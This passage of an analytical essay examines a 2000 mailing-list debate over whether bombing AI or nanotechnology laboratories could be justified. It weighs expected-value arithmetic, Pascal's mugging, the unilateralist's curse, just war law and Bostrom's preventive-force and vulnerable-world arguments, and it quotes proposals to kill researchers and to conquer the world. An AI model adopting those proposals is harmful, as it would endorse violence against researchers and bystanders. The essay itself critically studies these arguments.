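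Higher stakes can't justify a strike unless p·s is greater than r. Dividing both sides of the condition by L gives p·s > C/L + r. As L grows, C/L shrinks towards zero, so the researchers' deaths matter less in the comparison, but r doesn't change. This is true whether the catastrophe would kill 6 billion people or also prevent the births of trillions. It is the main weakness of the argument from unequal errors. Leitl weighed the loss of the world against the loss of a laboratory, but a strike that went badly wrong could also lead to the loss of the world.

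The size of the loss could still matter, because the formula uses the same L for the catastrophe a strike prevents and the one it causes. This is why the quarrel about aliens is relevant. If a runaway AI would kill the inhabitants of a thousand worlds, while grey goo would kill only ours, the larger loss belongs only on the left side, and no possible value of r could outweigh it. Yudkowsky therefore needed his claim, made almost in passing, that only the Earth was at stake. Finney's fifth assumption has the opposite effect. If mindless goo is a worse end than replacement by a curious superintelligence, a strike that replaces the AI risk with the goo risk needs an even better chance of success. For much of r, however, the two losses are the same, because a strike may simply lead to the same AI disaster at another laboratory.

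That leaves s and r, and most of the good objections in the thread were about one or the other, though nobody used the letters. On 30 September Atkins pointed out that many teams would try to build such an AI, and asked Yudkowsky why one with "white hats" should get there first. She was arguing against his trust in engineers, but her point also counts against bombing, since destroying one team would stop little. On 5 October she told Leitl that culling research without public support or a clear idea of the destination was "itself quite dangerous". She also said that the researchers killed would have been a large part of humanity's hope of getting off "this mudball". If she was right, their deaths would do harm beyond C, because the same people might have prevented some other disaster.

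Leitl's remedy for grey goo was to bomb its developers too ("there goes that warhead"). This helps his case only if those strikes work better than the ones on AI laboratories. If they also have a one in ten chance of success, they reduce the extra danger in the example from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent, and the campaign as a whole still does more harm than good, even before counting the risks of the extra bombings. Leitl himself conceded that enforcement would soon do more harm than good, which is what happens once r exceeds p·s.

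Yudkowsky argued on 2 October that the builders would know much more by the time they were ready to launch. They would have seen how the AI's goals worked in practice and whether it twisted their suggestions. He wanted it to give reasonable answers in cases nobody had specified, and to stay friendly through at least one major change it had made, without help, to its own philosophy or design. Passing such tests should lower an informed person's estimate of p for that project, but good behaviour in a weak system is limited evidence about a much stronger one. The tests also matter to the choice of target, because a bomber who destroys a careful team may leave the work to one that ran no tests, and so increase the danger.

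A strike could still be worthwhile. With p at 0.5 and s at 0.5, it would fail only if it added at least a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, so someone with that much confidence in both the danger and the remedy would have a strong case in these terms. How far a strike would set research back and how likely people with other fears would be to copy it are questions of evidence, and Leitl offered little on either. When Finney listed reasons why superhuman AI might take more than twenty years, including a slowdown in the growth of computer speed and the field's long record of over-optimism, Leitl replied that he wished he could know this, and that "too much is at stake", which is a point about the size of the loss rather than its probability.

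Finney's point about timing also matters because the formula compares a strike with doing nothing, while people who have twenty years can try other things first. If a peaceful measure would remove 5 per cent of the danger without drawbacks, a strike with s at 0.1 would remove only 5 per cent more, and half as large an r would cancel that benefit. Leitl himself proposed a peaceful measure in the message about the eggs. He wanted people to settle beyond the Earth as protection against grey goo and biological weapons, though he admitted this would not protect them from a superintelligence.

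### The people who die

So far C has been an ordinary number. Leitl had replied to Yudkowsky's charge of deliberate murder that he was "cool with that", as long as the person deciding was really sure and had considered the consequences of doing nothing.

Many moral philosophers think it is worse to kill people than to fail to save the same number. One way to include this is to count each person killed many times over, but that makes little difference here. If the strike kills 100 people and each counts a thousand times, C rises to 100,000, which is still far below 37.5 million. Someone who rejects the strike because of the prohibition on killing therefore has to treat that prohibition as nearly absolute, or question s and r.

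A better moral objection is that a strike would very probably kill people without preventing a disaster. Philosophers who usually forbid killing the innocent often allow an exception to prevent an enormous disaster, but their textbook examples tend to stipulate that the killing will work. In the example here, a strike prevents a catastrophe once in 160 times. In 150 of the other 159 cases the project would have done no harm, and in the remaining nine the disaster happens anyway.

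Leitl's phrase "who wouldn't listen" suggests that he thought the researchers would share the blame for their deaths because someone had warned them. Ignoring a good warning may have some moral weight, but it is a much weaker reason for killing than the usual one in self-defence, which is that the other person is attacking. It doesn't apply at all to the cleaners or to the families living near the laboratory, whom a nuclear weapon would also kill.

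### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

A well-known difficulty with Leitl's simplest version, which assumes a perfect strike with no side effects, is that it justifies killing people to prevent a very unlikely catastrophe. If the strike kills 100 people and the catastrophe would kill 6 billion, a one in 60 million chance of catastrophe is enough to break even. If he counts the planets across millions of light-years, the necessary chance is smaller still, and there is no lower limit below which it would be too small to act on.

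Philosophers call this feature fanaticism. Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defence of Fanaticism* (2022) defines a view as fanatical if, for any certain benefit and any probability above zero, however tiny, some prize is large enough that a chance of winning it with that probability is better than the certain benefit. The same reasoning applies to losses. Ordinary expected value is fanatical in this sense as long as there is no limit on how much value an outcome can have.

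Yudkowsky himself later gave the most famous illustration, in a 2007 blog post. He imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers to kill an unimaginably large number of people in a simulated world. He called this Pascal's mugging, after the seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal, who argued that even a small chance of infinite happiness in heaven is reason enough to believe in God. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but he can always name a larger number, and someone who strictly maximizes expected value seems obliged to pay. Most people think they should keep the five dollars, but it is hard to explain why without accepting something just as strange.

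Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2024), argue that no explanation is comfortable. Every theory must either recommend giving up any sure thing for a minute chance of something vast enough, permit passing up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk, or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Wilkinson accepts fanaticism because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

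This literature helps Finney, who was warning Leitl against drastic action "based on distant extrapolations", less than it first seems to, because the probabilities in the example are not tiny. The naturalist Buffon proposed in the eighteenth century that people should treat chances below one in 10,000 as zero. One in sixteen is 625 times larger than that, and no sensible person would board an aeroplane with that chance of crashing. A critic who wants to dismiss Leitl as a fanatic must first show that p·s is extremely small, not just call the scenario far-fetched.

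The literature is more useful against any argument that relies on L alone. The oldest reply to Pascal is that there might be a god who punishes people for believing out of self-interest, so the infinite stakes appear on both sides and cancel out. The strike's side effects cancel the stakes in Leitl's argument in the same way. A person who accepts fanaticism must also take seriously a tiny chance that the bombing causes the end of the world. Someone who ignores tiny chances may have to ignore that one too. The same criticism applies to Yudkowsky's grey goo if he can say only that it might happen.

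Hanson proposed another way out of Pascal's mugging, which was to be especially sceptical of any claim that one person's choice will decide the fate of a huge number of others, since very few people can ever be in that position. This scepticism is healthy, but it applies to claims about the bomber as well as claims about the laboratory. In his 2008 exchange with Yudkowsky, Hanson imagined a company that expected its tools to become good enough to dominate most industries. He granted that even a very small chance of such a gain might tempt an investor, but asked what it would take to convince anyone that the chance was even that high.

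The same question applies to s and r. If both p·s and r are guesses at a fraction of one per cent, a small error in either can change whether a strike is expected to save lives or lose them. With 6 billion people at risk, an error of a tenth of a percentage point in r changes the expected deaths by 6 million. Leitl treated the size of the loss as a reason to accept some mistakes, but a larger loss also makes a mistake about the strike more harmful.

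## Who may decide that a project must be stopped by force?

If guesses about the danger and the strike are so unreliable, it matters whose guesses count. On 29 September 2000 Yudkowsky asked Leitl why the guesses of the person with the bomb should prevail. He doubted that Leitl could be "so very, very sure" of knowing better than a laboratory's own staff. The staff, he argued, would have understood AI well enough to create one, while Leitl "would not have written the code".

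Yudkowsky wanted to leave the decision to the builders. He expected one group to create one mind that would bring about the Singularity, whatever policy anyone adopted. He agreed that people who must go on dealing with one another need votes and laws. But he saw the launch of the first superhuman AI as a one-time engineering decision, and he thought politics and force would only reduce the chance of a good result. He said he would trust Drexler, several other people he named, and any AI programmer who had not specifically proved untrustworthy. He wrote that it was natural to think "nobody except 'me' can possibly be trusted", but that this idea led to endless infighting.

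Within the hour, Yudkowsky added that the job took competence as well as good intentions. He was not "screamingly enthusiastic" about the competence of whoever would build the first AI, but he didn't think he had a choice.

He was right that the builders would know more about their own program. But they are the people least likely to doubt it, since somebody who expects an AI to kill everyone rarely spends years building it. His point that the decision is unique also weakens his case. People who face the same choice repeatedly can learn from their mistakes, but nobody can correct a choice that ends the world, so such a choice needs more outside checking than an ordinary one.

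Hanson called Yudkowsky's view "the Spock theory of who to trust", after the unemotional character in *Star Trek*. On this theory, scientists should run things because they aren't emotional, and markets shouldn't because they might give influence to any emotional person. Hanson pointed out that if the public believed scientists knew better, nobody would bet against them in a market, and scientists would in effect run the Earthweb. Yudkowsky didn't expect the public to believe this, so Hanson concluded that Yudkowsky preferred to impose on people a choice "they wouldn't choose for themselves".

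This charge was awkward for someone who had just appealed to the list's dislike of coercion. A team that launches a superintelligence without asking anyone has decided for everybody else, even if it never threatens anybody. But markets have a weakness here too. The philosopher Nick Bostrom remarked in *Existential Risks* (2002) that only a fool would bet on human extinction, because the winner could never collect.

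### A rule that everyone applies

On 1 October Yudkowsky wrote that Leitl's theories led to a world in which people could murder the developers of any technology they disliked. He asked whether such a "systemic process" for dealing with new technologies would really give better results than a nonviolent one. He then quoted a *Calvin and Hobbes* cartoon in which Calvin declares that the end justifies the means, Hobbes pushes him into a mud hole for being in the way, and Calvin protests that he meant the rule only for himself.

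Leitl replied that everybody is already free to do anything they like, and "the question is rather whether they can". He said that fear of retaliation and good security at his compound would protect him from an attacker. He didn't know whether the process would give better results, and he preferred to keep an open mind.

Leitl had a point, because a moral rule does not stop people who reject it. But Yudkowsky was asking what decent people should permit themselves to do, and posting guards doesn't settle that. Leitl's test of a "convincing threat" doesn't settle it either, because each person who adopts the test has to decide for himself whether a threat is convincing.

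Sixteen years later, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gave this worry a mathematical form. It covers any action that one member of a group can take alone, that affects everybody, and that its supporters believe serves the common good. One of its examples is Thomas Austin, who in 1859 had a dozen or two rabbits shipped to Australia, believing they could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same, so it was enough for one of them to think it a good idea.

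Suppose that bombing a certain laboratory would be a mistake, and that N people are able to do it. Each judges the case independently, and each wrongly decides to strike with probability f. The chance that one person holds back is 1 − f, so the chance that they all do is (1 − f) multiplied by itself N times. The chance that at least one of them strikes is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^N

If f is 1 per cent and N is 200, the chance of a mistaken strike is about 87 per cent. The laboratory will probably be destroyed even though each of the 200 people judges such cases correctly 99 times in 100. The table gives the chance for other values.

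| Each person's chance of error | 9 people | 200 people | 20,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.09% | 2% | 86% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 18% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 9% | 87% | over 99.9% |

CYMM had imagined 20,000 young people writing AI in dormitories and living rooms. If as many people were able to attack laboratories, and each had only a one in 10,000 chance of attacking wrongly, at least one wrongful attack would still be likely.

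Bostrom and colleagues derive f, the chance that any one person wrongly approves of a harmful action, from a simple model of judgement. An action has a true value, which is negative if it does more harm than good, and each person sees that value plus a random error. If the errors follow a bell curve and the action is worse than doing nothing by one standard deviation (roughly the size of a typical error), f is about 16 per cent. With four people, the chance that somebody does it is then about one half. If the action is worse than doing nothing by about 2.3 standard deviations, f falls to 1 per cent, but in a large group somebody will still often do it, even though nearly all the members can see that it is bad.

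The name comes from the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the winning bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value. As a group grows, its average estimate usually becomes more accurate, while its highest estimate moves further above the truth. When any one person can act alone, what happens depends on the highest estimate.

The same arithmetic applies to Yudkowsky's trust in the builders. If ten teams each have an unsafe design, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly believing that its own is safe, the chance that at least one launches is about 65 per cent. Yudkowsky's rule therefore leaves the decision to the team that most overestimates its own work, much as Leitl's rule leaves it to the most frightened person with a bomb.

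### What the model assumes, and what consultation changes

Bostrom and colleagues assume that everyone wants what is best for all, that it doesn't matter who carries out the action, and that each person's mistakes are independent of everyone else's. The first assumption is optimistic, because a real group of possible attackers would include people with grudges and commercial rivals, which makes an unjustified attack more likely.

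Assuming that the 200 people judge independently may exaggerate the danger, because people who read the same novels and the same mailing list tend to make the same mistakes. If all 200 always judged alike, the chance of a mistaken strike would be 1 per cent, the same as for one person, but they would also gain nothing by asking one another for advice.

This affects Leitl's proposed safeguard of getting second, third and fourth opinions. If a would-be attacker must persuade three advisers, and each of the four has an independent 1 per cent chance of wrongly favouring a strike, all four will be wrong only once in 100 million cases. With 200 would-be attackers, each consulting three different advisers, the chance of a mistaken strike is about one in 500,000. But people usually consult those who think as they do. If each adviser repeats the attacker's mistake nine times out of ten, the chance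 of a mistaken strike falls only from 87 per cent without advisers to about 77 per cent.

A binding vote among the people able to act gives more protection against a mistaken strike. If five people each have an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly favouring a strike, the chance that at least one of them does is about 41 per cent, while the chance that a majority does is less than 1 per cent. Bostrom and colleagues would let people disagree with the majority as long as they abide by its decision, or, in their words, "comply in action, defy in thought". Their best precedent comes from 1974, when a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its dangers. They met at Asilomar in February 1975, and research resumed under agreed guidelines.

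People can also make a correction without talking to each other. A person's willingness to act makes a difference only if nobody else is willing, so he should ask what he would believe if he knew that everyone else had considered acting and declined. In one version of the model, a person deciding alone should act if his estimate of the action's value is above zero, but each of four people should act only if his estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. Someone in what Leitl called the driver's seat should therefore ask why no other government with similar information has already struck.

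Anyone consulted about a planned strike might warn the target. Requiring everyone to agree also lets any one person block an action that really is necessary. If four people each have an independent 70 per cent chance of recognising a genuine danger, all four will recognise it only about 24 per cent of the time.

Bostrom and colleagues also admit that history may be evidence against their view, because much progress came from people who ignored the majority. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who gave the Pentagon Papers to the press although most people with the necessary security clearance would presumably have voted against it. An essay called *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* bases its argument on this admission. But the public could argue about what Ellsberg's documents meant, whereas people killed in a bombing get no chance to reply. The ordinary prohibition on murder already makes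 people very reluctant to act alone in this way, and the table is a reason to keep that prohibition.

### Private attackers and governments

When Leitl moved from "I would" to "the old legislative/executive thing", he reduced the number of people who could wrongly decide to use force. If each of 200 private judges has a 1 per cent chance of making that mistake, the chance that at least one does is 87 per cent. For the nine governments that have nuclear weapons today, with the same error rate, it is about 9 per cent.

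Governments have other advantages over private attackers. They can send inspectors, question witnesses and let the researchers defend themselves in court, so their judgement ought to be better, and voters and judges can punish them if it isn't. They also have milder options than killing. A government that is worried about a laboratory on its own territory can cut off the electricity or arrest the director, so it has hardly any reason to bomb the place. Private people have none of these powers, and in most legal systems they may use deadly force only against an attack that is happening or about to happen. Someone who killed people by blowing up a laboratory over what its program might do in ten years would therefore be guilty of murder.

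Military force is therefore a serious question mainly when the laboratory is in a country that refuses to act. Yudkowsky later asked governments to enforce limits on AI in such countries too.

### Imminence in ethics and law

Just war theory concerns when war is morally permissible. Most of its modern writers accept pre-emptive war, against an enemy who is about to attack, but reject preventive war, against one who might become a threat later. They usually argue that almost any rising power frightens its neighbours, so a rule that let them attack would cause more wars than it prevented.

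Michael Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), thought that a state may strike before an attack is imminent if its enemy clearly intends to injure it, is actively preparing to do so, and would become much more dangerous if the state waited. An AI project of the kind Leitl feared could meet the third condition and, with some stretching, the second. But the researchers don't intend to injure anyone, and Walzer's case for striking first depends heavily on the enemy's intention.

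The law has a stricter test, which comes from a dispute between Britain and the United States. In December 1837 a British force crossed the Niagara River and burned the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American Secretary of State, wrote in 1841 that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", and that it had used no more force than the need required. Britain accepted the test in 1842 and argued that the raid had met it.

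Leitl's procedure almost inevitably fails this test, because anyone with time to collect four opinions has had time to deliberate, and probably a choice of means.

A serious reply is that imminence matters only because it shows that nothing else will work. If a hostage knows that his captors will kill him next week, and tonight is his only chance to overpower the guard, most people would let him take it. Leitl believed that an AI would be unstoppable once it had escaped, so the last chance to stop it might come long before it harmed anyone. Some lawyers now interpret imminence this way, as the last opportunity to act. But unlike the hostage, who knows what his captors intend, a government watching a laboratory has to guess both that the disaster will happen and that no better opportunity will come, and a frightened government can very easily make the second guess.

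The text of the United Nations Charter of 1945 is stricter. Article 2(4) forbids the threat or use of force against another state's territory or independence. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the necessary measures. Lawyers disagree about whether this allows a state to strike just before an attack. Far fewer believe it allows preventive force against a more distant threat. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and called it self-defence, the Security Council condemned the raid unanimously.

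Writing software is not an armed attack, so Article 51 would hardly cover a raid on a foreign AI laboratory. The Security Council could authorise one by finding that the project threatened international peace. In 2004 a panel appointed by the UN Secretary-General recommended this route for preventive action in general. It refused to let states decide on their own for the same reason as Yudkowsky: "Allowing one to so act is to allow all." But any of the five permanent members can veto action that the others think necessary, which Bostrom and colleagues treat as the unilateralist's curse in reverse. The United States and China, which have most of the leading AI laboratories today, both have a veto.

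### Can a researcher acting in good faith be a target?

Philosophers call a person liable to defensive harm if, because of how she has acted, harming her to stop a threat does her no wrong. A murderer about to stab someone is liable, but a passer-by whom the defender uses as a shield is not. Most AI researchers fall somewhere between these two cases.

If liability requires blame, a researcher who has honestly considered the dangers and concluded that her design is safe is probably not liable, even if she is wrong. She might be liable if she had good evidence of the danger and chose not to look at it.

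The philosopher Jeff McMahan argues for a looser condition. He imagines a conscientious driver who maintains her car and drives carefully, until a freak accident sends it towards a pedestrian. McMahan thinks the pedestrian may kill her if there is no other way to survive. She is not to blame, but she chose an activity that she knew had a small chance of killing somebody, so it is fairer for her to bear the harm than for the pedestrian to. An AI researcher who knows that her work carries some risk of catastrophe closely resembles this driver, but she endangers 6 billion people.

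But the driver is liable because her car really is about to hit someone. If the chance of catastrophe is one in sixteen, as in the earlier illustration, then in fifteen cases out of sixteen the researchers threaten nobody, and someone who bombs them has killed people who were never going to hurt him. Even in the sixteenth case, the harm has to prevent the catastrophe, and it has to be necessary, which it isn't if an arrest would be enough. Some people in a laboratory also have very little to do with the launch. Someone who maintained the payroll system has contributed less to the danger than a driver does by starting her car.

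So on McMahan's view, a good-faith researcher could become liable if she were about to release an AI that really would kill people and nobody could stop her by gentler means. This applies to someone minutes away from a launch, but not to the staff of a research programme that is years from finishing.

### Bostrom's case for a last resort

Soon after the Extropians' argument, Bostrom made a more careful case for force by governments in *Existential Risks*. He wrote a first version in 2001 and thanked Hanson and Brian Atkins for their comments on it. He wanted states to keep a "last-resort readiness for preemptive action", and he used a story about nanotechnology to explain why.

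In Bostrom's scenario, a leading laboratory has just built a general assembler, a machine that can construct a wide range of objects atom by atom. It is now much easier to build a self-copying machine that destroys the biosphere than to build a defence against one, and designs for the destructive kind may already be on the internet. Most of the research behind the assembler is public, so other laboratories will soon have their own. Sooner or later a hostile government, a hate group or a lone psychopath will release something fatal. Bostrom concluded that the world would have to control assemblers until a defence was ready, with temporary limits on their use and thorough monitoring. Most nations would probably agree, and others would give in to pressure. If persuasion failed, the coalition of nations that had agreed should use force.

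He thought the force should be decisive but no greater than its purpose required, and that the attackers might owe compensation to the people of the offending country, many of whom would have had little to do with their leaders' decision. He also wanted people to debate the moral question in advance, because democracies find it hard to act without public support, and if they waited for the danger to be demonstrated, it might be too late to prevent a catastrophe.

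Bostrom called such a strike pre-emptive, although the usual term is preventive. He argued that even if there is no hostile intention, a decision to go ahead without sufficient regulation "must be interpreted as an act of aggression", because it would endanger the world more than firing several nuclear missiles in random directions. His claim about the risk is plausible, but people who fire missiles know what missiles do, while a government that goes ahead with assemblers might sincerely believe that the alarm is exaggerated.

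The decision is easy in Bostrom's story because the reader knows the facts. A real government would have to find out whether its situation matched the one in the story or only resembled it. In 2003 the United States and its allies, which had some of the best-funded intelligence services in the world, invaded Iraq largely on the ground that it had weapons of mass destruction. Inspectors later found no stockpiles. Bostrom's later work on the unilateralist's curse also applies here. In one of its examples, each of twenty countries could cool the planet by spraying particles into the air, and nineteen decide against it but the twentieth goes ahead.

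Bostrom's paper supports Leitl less than it may seem to. Bostrom listed badly programmed superintelligence among the ways humanity could die out, but he wanted superintelligence early, because it could advise on policy and speed up defences against nanotechnology. The main exception he allowed was that uploading might be a safer way to reach it. Bombing AI laboratories would have delayed the technology that he hoped would reduce the other risks. His argument would apply to AI only if the danger from AI were nearly as certain as the danger in his story.

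### The vulnerable world

By 2019 Bostrom was less interested in single strikes than in permanent institutions. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white or grey, and a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He imagined a world where anybody could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. In that world, a few people who wanted to destroy cities would be enough to ruin civilisation.

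His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments cannot reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, nations cannot reliably solve their most serious shared problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

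If it is true, general protection would need extremely effective policing inside countries and strong government between them. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, which software monitors for signs of mass murder. This would cost about 140 dollars a person each year, less than 1 per cent of world output. He adds that a frightened public might support locking up anyone with more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting to destroy a city, which could mean jailing about a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Leitl had made a similar remark about finding brilliant but disturbed people early, but he offered it as proof of how evil he was.

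Bostrom is surprisingly permissive about who should decide. As far as his vulnerable world hypothesis goes, it would be enough for one superpower to become so dominant that it could impose a solution on everyone else in a dire emergency. He doesn't recommend this. He says that surveillance could protect tyrants from rebellion and that a captured world government might permanently end political progress, and he doesn't say whether the benefits would outweigh the risks.

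In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson complained that Bostrom looked for new advantages of strong government without looking equally hard for new disadvantages. Hanson had seen no data series showing that small groups were becoming able to do more damage. Anders Sandberg, one of Bostrom's co-authors on the unilateralist's curse, had plotted an index of how deadly weapons are and also reported no strong trend for small actors. Hanson cited the legal warning that "bad cases make bad law", arguing that for every unlikely disaster that calls for more government, somebody can think of an equally unlikely one that calls for less, and that it is very hard to weigh them.

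The missing trend makes a black ball less likely but doesn't rule one out, since one discovery could break the pattern. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and deserts of magnesium dust. Its inhabitants would hardly know what fire was, and burning the whole surface would seem absurd to them until their chemists learned that a little oxygen and a strong spark would do it. Nielsen treats Bostrom's hypothesis and its opposite, a "Friendly World Hypothesis", as ends of a range. He takes the danger seriously enough to doubt that open research can continue forever, but he wants any replacement to keep most of the benefits of liberal institutions.

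Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, worries that heavy policing would create some of the people it was meant to catch. His paper *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* names this effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A novel isn't evidence of how often this happens, but Bostrom's argument depends on the number of would-be destroyers, so policing that increases their number could defeat its own purpose. Ćirković would rather fight totalitarian movements and map possible technologies in advance, so that people know which ones are dangerous.

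Neither better policing nor world government would necessarily catch the mistake that Leitl feared most. Bostrom describes a category of technologies whose builders go ahead because they sincerely but wrongly believe the benefits outweigh the costs. He writes that in such cases the main actors would proceed even if they coordinated perfectly. If the leading AI experts mistakenly thought a project was safe, a world authority that relied on their judgment would let it continue.

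## Would destroying laboratories have stopped the research?

Destroying a laboratory, even when it is the right decision, achieves little if the same work continues elsewhere. Members of the Extropians list had argued about this a year before Leitl's talk of warheads, in a thread about both nanotechnology and AI.

A member named Edwin Evans had suggested that governments might postpone a nanotechnological disaster by banning assemblers, or even the sale of atomic force microscopes, which scan a surface with a fine probe and can move single atoms. Because the work took a lot of money and organisation, he thought a ban "could conceivably be quite effective". Yudkowsky (1999) answered on 1 September in *Principle of Nonsuppression* by quoting a web page whose author wanted to sponsor uploading but regarded conscious AI as "one of the biggest liabilities". He wanted his allies to watch AI research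 closely and see it "curbed if necessary". Yudkowsky guessed that den Otter had written the page, and den Otter confirmed it.

Yudkowsky worried that people who favoured rival technologies might be so busy sabotaging one another that grey goo or an insane superintelligence would kill them all. He also worried that the wrong people would end up with the technology. Iraq, rather than the United States, might get nanotechnology, or an AI project might have to work in secret, where no outsider could correct its mistakes. He doubted that anyone could frighten politicians about one technology without their noticing the rest, so lobbying for a "Nanotechnology Suppression Act" would produce a "Comprehensive Ultratechnology Regulation Bill".

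He illustrated his own first problem, apparently without meaning to, when he wrote that he might have no choice but to push for regulation of nanotechnology if den Otter's side got AI regulated.

Den Otter replied that there were better ways to curb a technology than a government ban. He expected the American military to carry on regardless of civilian law. He thought a public scare would mostly make projects tighten their security, which was good because it "would buy us some time". Yudkowsky asked, "Buy *who* some time?" Den Otter also disputed the claim that suppression only does damage, citing nuclear weapons. Suppressing their spread had been a great idea, he wrote, and without it "we probably wouldn't be here right now".

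### Conquest as a safety measure

Yudkowsky accepted the example and narrowed his principle to fit it. He opposed suppressing the research and development that create a technology, but he was "fully in favor" of suppressing its proliferation. Zyvex was a small Texas company that hoped to build molecular assemblers, and he wrote that once it had nanotechnology, he would support "their immediately conquering the world to prevent anyone else from getting it". He thought the owners of the first nuclear weapons should have done the same. He argued that if the good guys declined to conquer the world each time somebody invented a powerful new weapon, a bad guy would sooner or later get to the decisive one first.

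A member who signed himself Mark, and whose employer designed computer chips, objected to this. He wrote that "all these control freaks" scared him most about the future, and he named Yudkowsky and den Otter as the most obvious ones on the list. He accused Yudkowsky of being willing to destroy the Earth in a nanotechnological war to prevent such a war. He also thought they overestimated the pace of change. Programmers, he said, were only just starting to use features that his firm had put in its chips years before, so the idea that nanotechnological death machines would surround everybody within days was "blatantly absurd".

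Den Otter also opposed conquest. He argued that in 1945 the United States had only a short lead over the Soviet Union and had used up its bombs on Japan, so the Soviet army could have held out until it had bombs of its own. Even if America had won, he thought, it would probably have become a nasty dictatorship facing endless revolts, "Vietnam on a global scale". He preferred to talk individual scientists out of dangerous work. He believed that many builders of the atomic bomb had regretted it, and that the builders of AI might not live to regret theirs. For the few who resisted "even the harshest psychological warfare", he hinted at more drastic measures, which might not have to include killing, then joked about a Zombie Gun.

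Yudkowsky told Mark that ordinary violence has a stable solution, in which people stay able to fight and join forces against anyone who attacks first, but that nanotechnology might let the first attacker wipe out everyone else. He therefore thought that whoever got nanotechnology first had a responsibility to stop it spreading "by any means necessary". He said he had no interest in any other power it might bring, and he doubted that the first owner would have good enough software to stop the spread. He really wanted AI, which he thought would make this unnecessary.

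Yudkowsky's distinction between creation and proliferation makes sense only from the first owner's point of view. For a rival firm a year behind Zyvex, a ban on proliferation would ban its own research and give it the same reasons to hide or resort to sabotage that he had predicted a few hours earlier. The distinction also changes how his later quarrel with Leitl looks. Leitl would have used force before anyone had the dangerous technology, while Yudkowsky in 1999 would have let the first successful group use force against everybody who came after.

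By January 2000 nonsuppression had become one of the principles that Yudkowsky proposed for people working to bring about the Singularity. Suppressing technologies, Yudkowsky (2000) wrote in *The Singularitarian Principles*, was "like trying to steer a car by shooting out the tires". He compared attempts at suppression to a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both do better if neither attacks than if both do. For every person who thinks AI will save the world and nanotechnology will destroy it, he supposed, somebody else believes the reverse. If each tries to crush the other's field, they hand the future to organisations with less foresight than either of them. He also doubted his own judgement, since he could not know, for instance, that nanotechnology research wasn't necessary for building an AI's hardware.

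The principle had an exception for self-defence. Any project that deliberately moved against yours was "fair game for direct opposition". This exception works only if people can tell who struck first, and saboteurs usually try to hide this.

Whether anyone could suppress a technology also depended on the size of its equipment. Robert Bradbury, another member, pointed out that uranium mines, separation plants and rocket launchers are large, expensive and "fairly observable". Biotechnology and nanotechnology needed less material, space and money every year, so he thought basement operations were highly probable and any list of restricted equipment would have to keep growing. He was amazed that a couple of scientists in Moscow had built an atomic force microscope during Russia's financial collapse. Leitl, less surprised, wrote that about $2,000 of hardware was enough, and much less for someone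 willing to put in a lot of work.

### Policing programmers

When Leitl proposed force against AI projects a year later, CYMM raised the basement problem again and thought it worse for software. CYMM expected a "cult of mind hackers" by 2010 that would camouflage and encrypt its programs on enormous hard drives and decrypt them only as they ran. Leitl had talked of bombing somebody who was about to succeed "despite an universal moratorium", which assumes that nearly everyone would comply. CYMM did not believe they would, and concluded that if superhuman AI was possible, people might have to live with it.

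Brian Atkins doubted that governments would even try to stop the research. Software companies were already advertising "intelligent" programs, and he warned that these would be in use everywhere by the time officials wanted to regulate them. He thought it extremely unlikely that the American government would outlaw a huge market. Police, he added, would also have to distinguish useful smart software from the kind that might lead to general intelligence, despite very strong encryption. Samantha Atkins agreed about the politics, because people already depended on narrow AI programs for important jobs. She expected much of the public's fear to "melt away" once AI assistants helped people with their own work. She thought the worst reaction would come if somebody built a superintelligence in a basement and suddenly revealed it to the world.

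Finney thought Turing Police were quite possible. He expected AI to progress slowly and publicly, because companies would use every improvement immediately. People would therefore be arguing about the ethics of intelligent machines long before a superhuman one existed, and if they were more worried than hopeful, they might well demand restrictions. Bill Joy had already included robotics among his dangerous technologies, and Finney could imagine AI research on an official list of forbidden technologies. Brian Atkins laughed at the idea that the public would be well aware of the state of the art.

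When pressed on whether the police would be any use, Finney said he thought they might be, but that he was predicting, not recommending. He argued that writing a superhuman AI anonymously, through scattered groups protected by encryption, would be orders of magnitude harder than any open-source project of the day. The reward was distant and hypothetical, so only people with an almost ideological commitment would keep at it. He expected a few small, uncoordinated efforts that would move much more slowly than open research and have a low chance of success.

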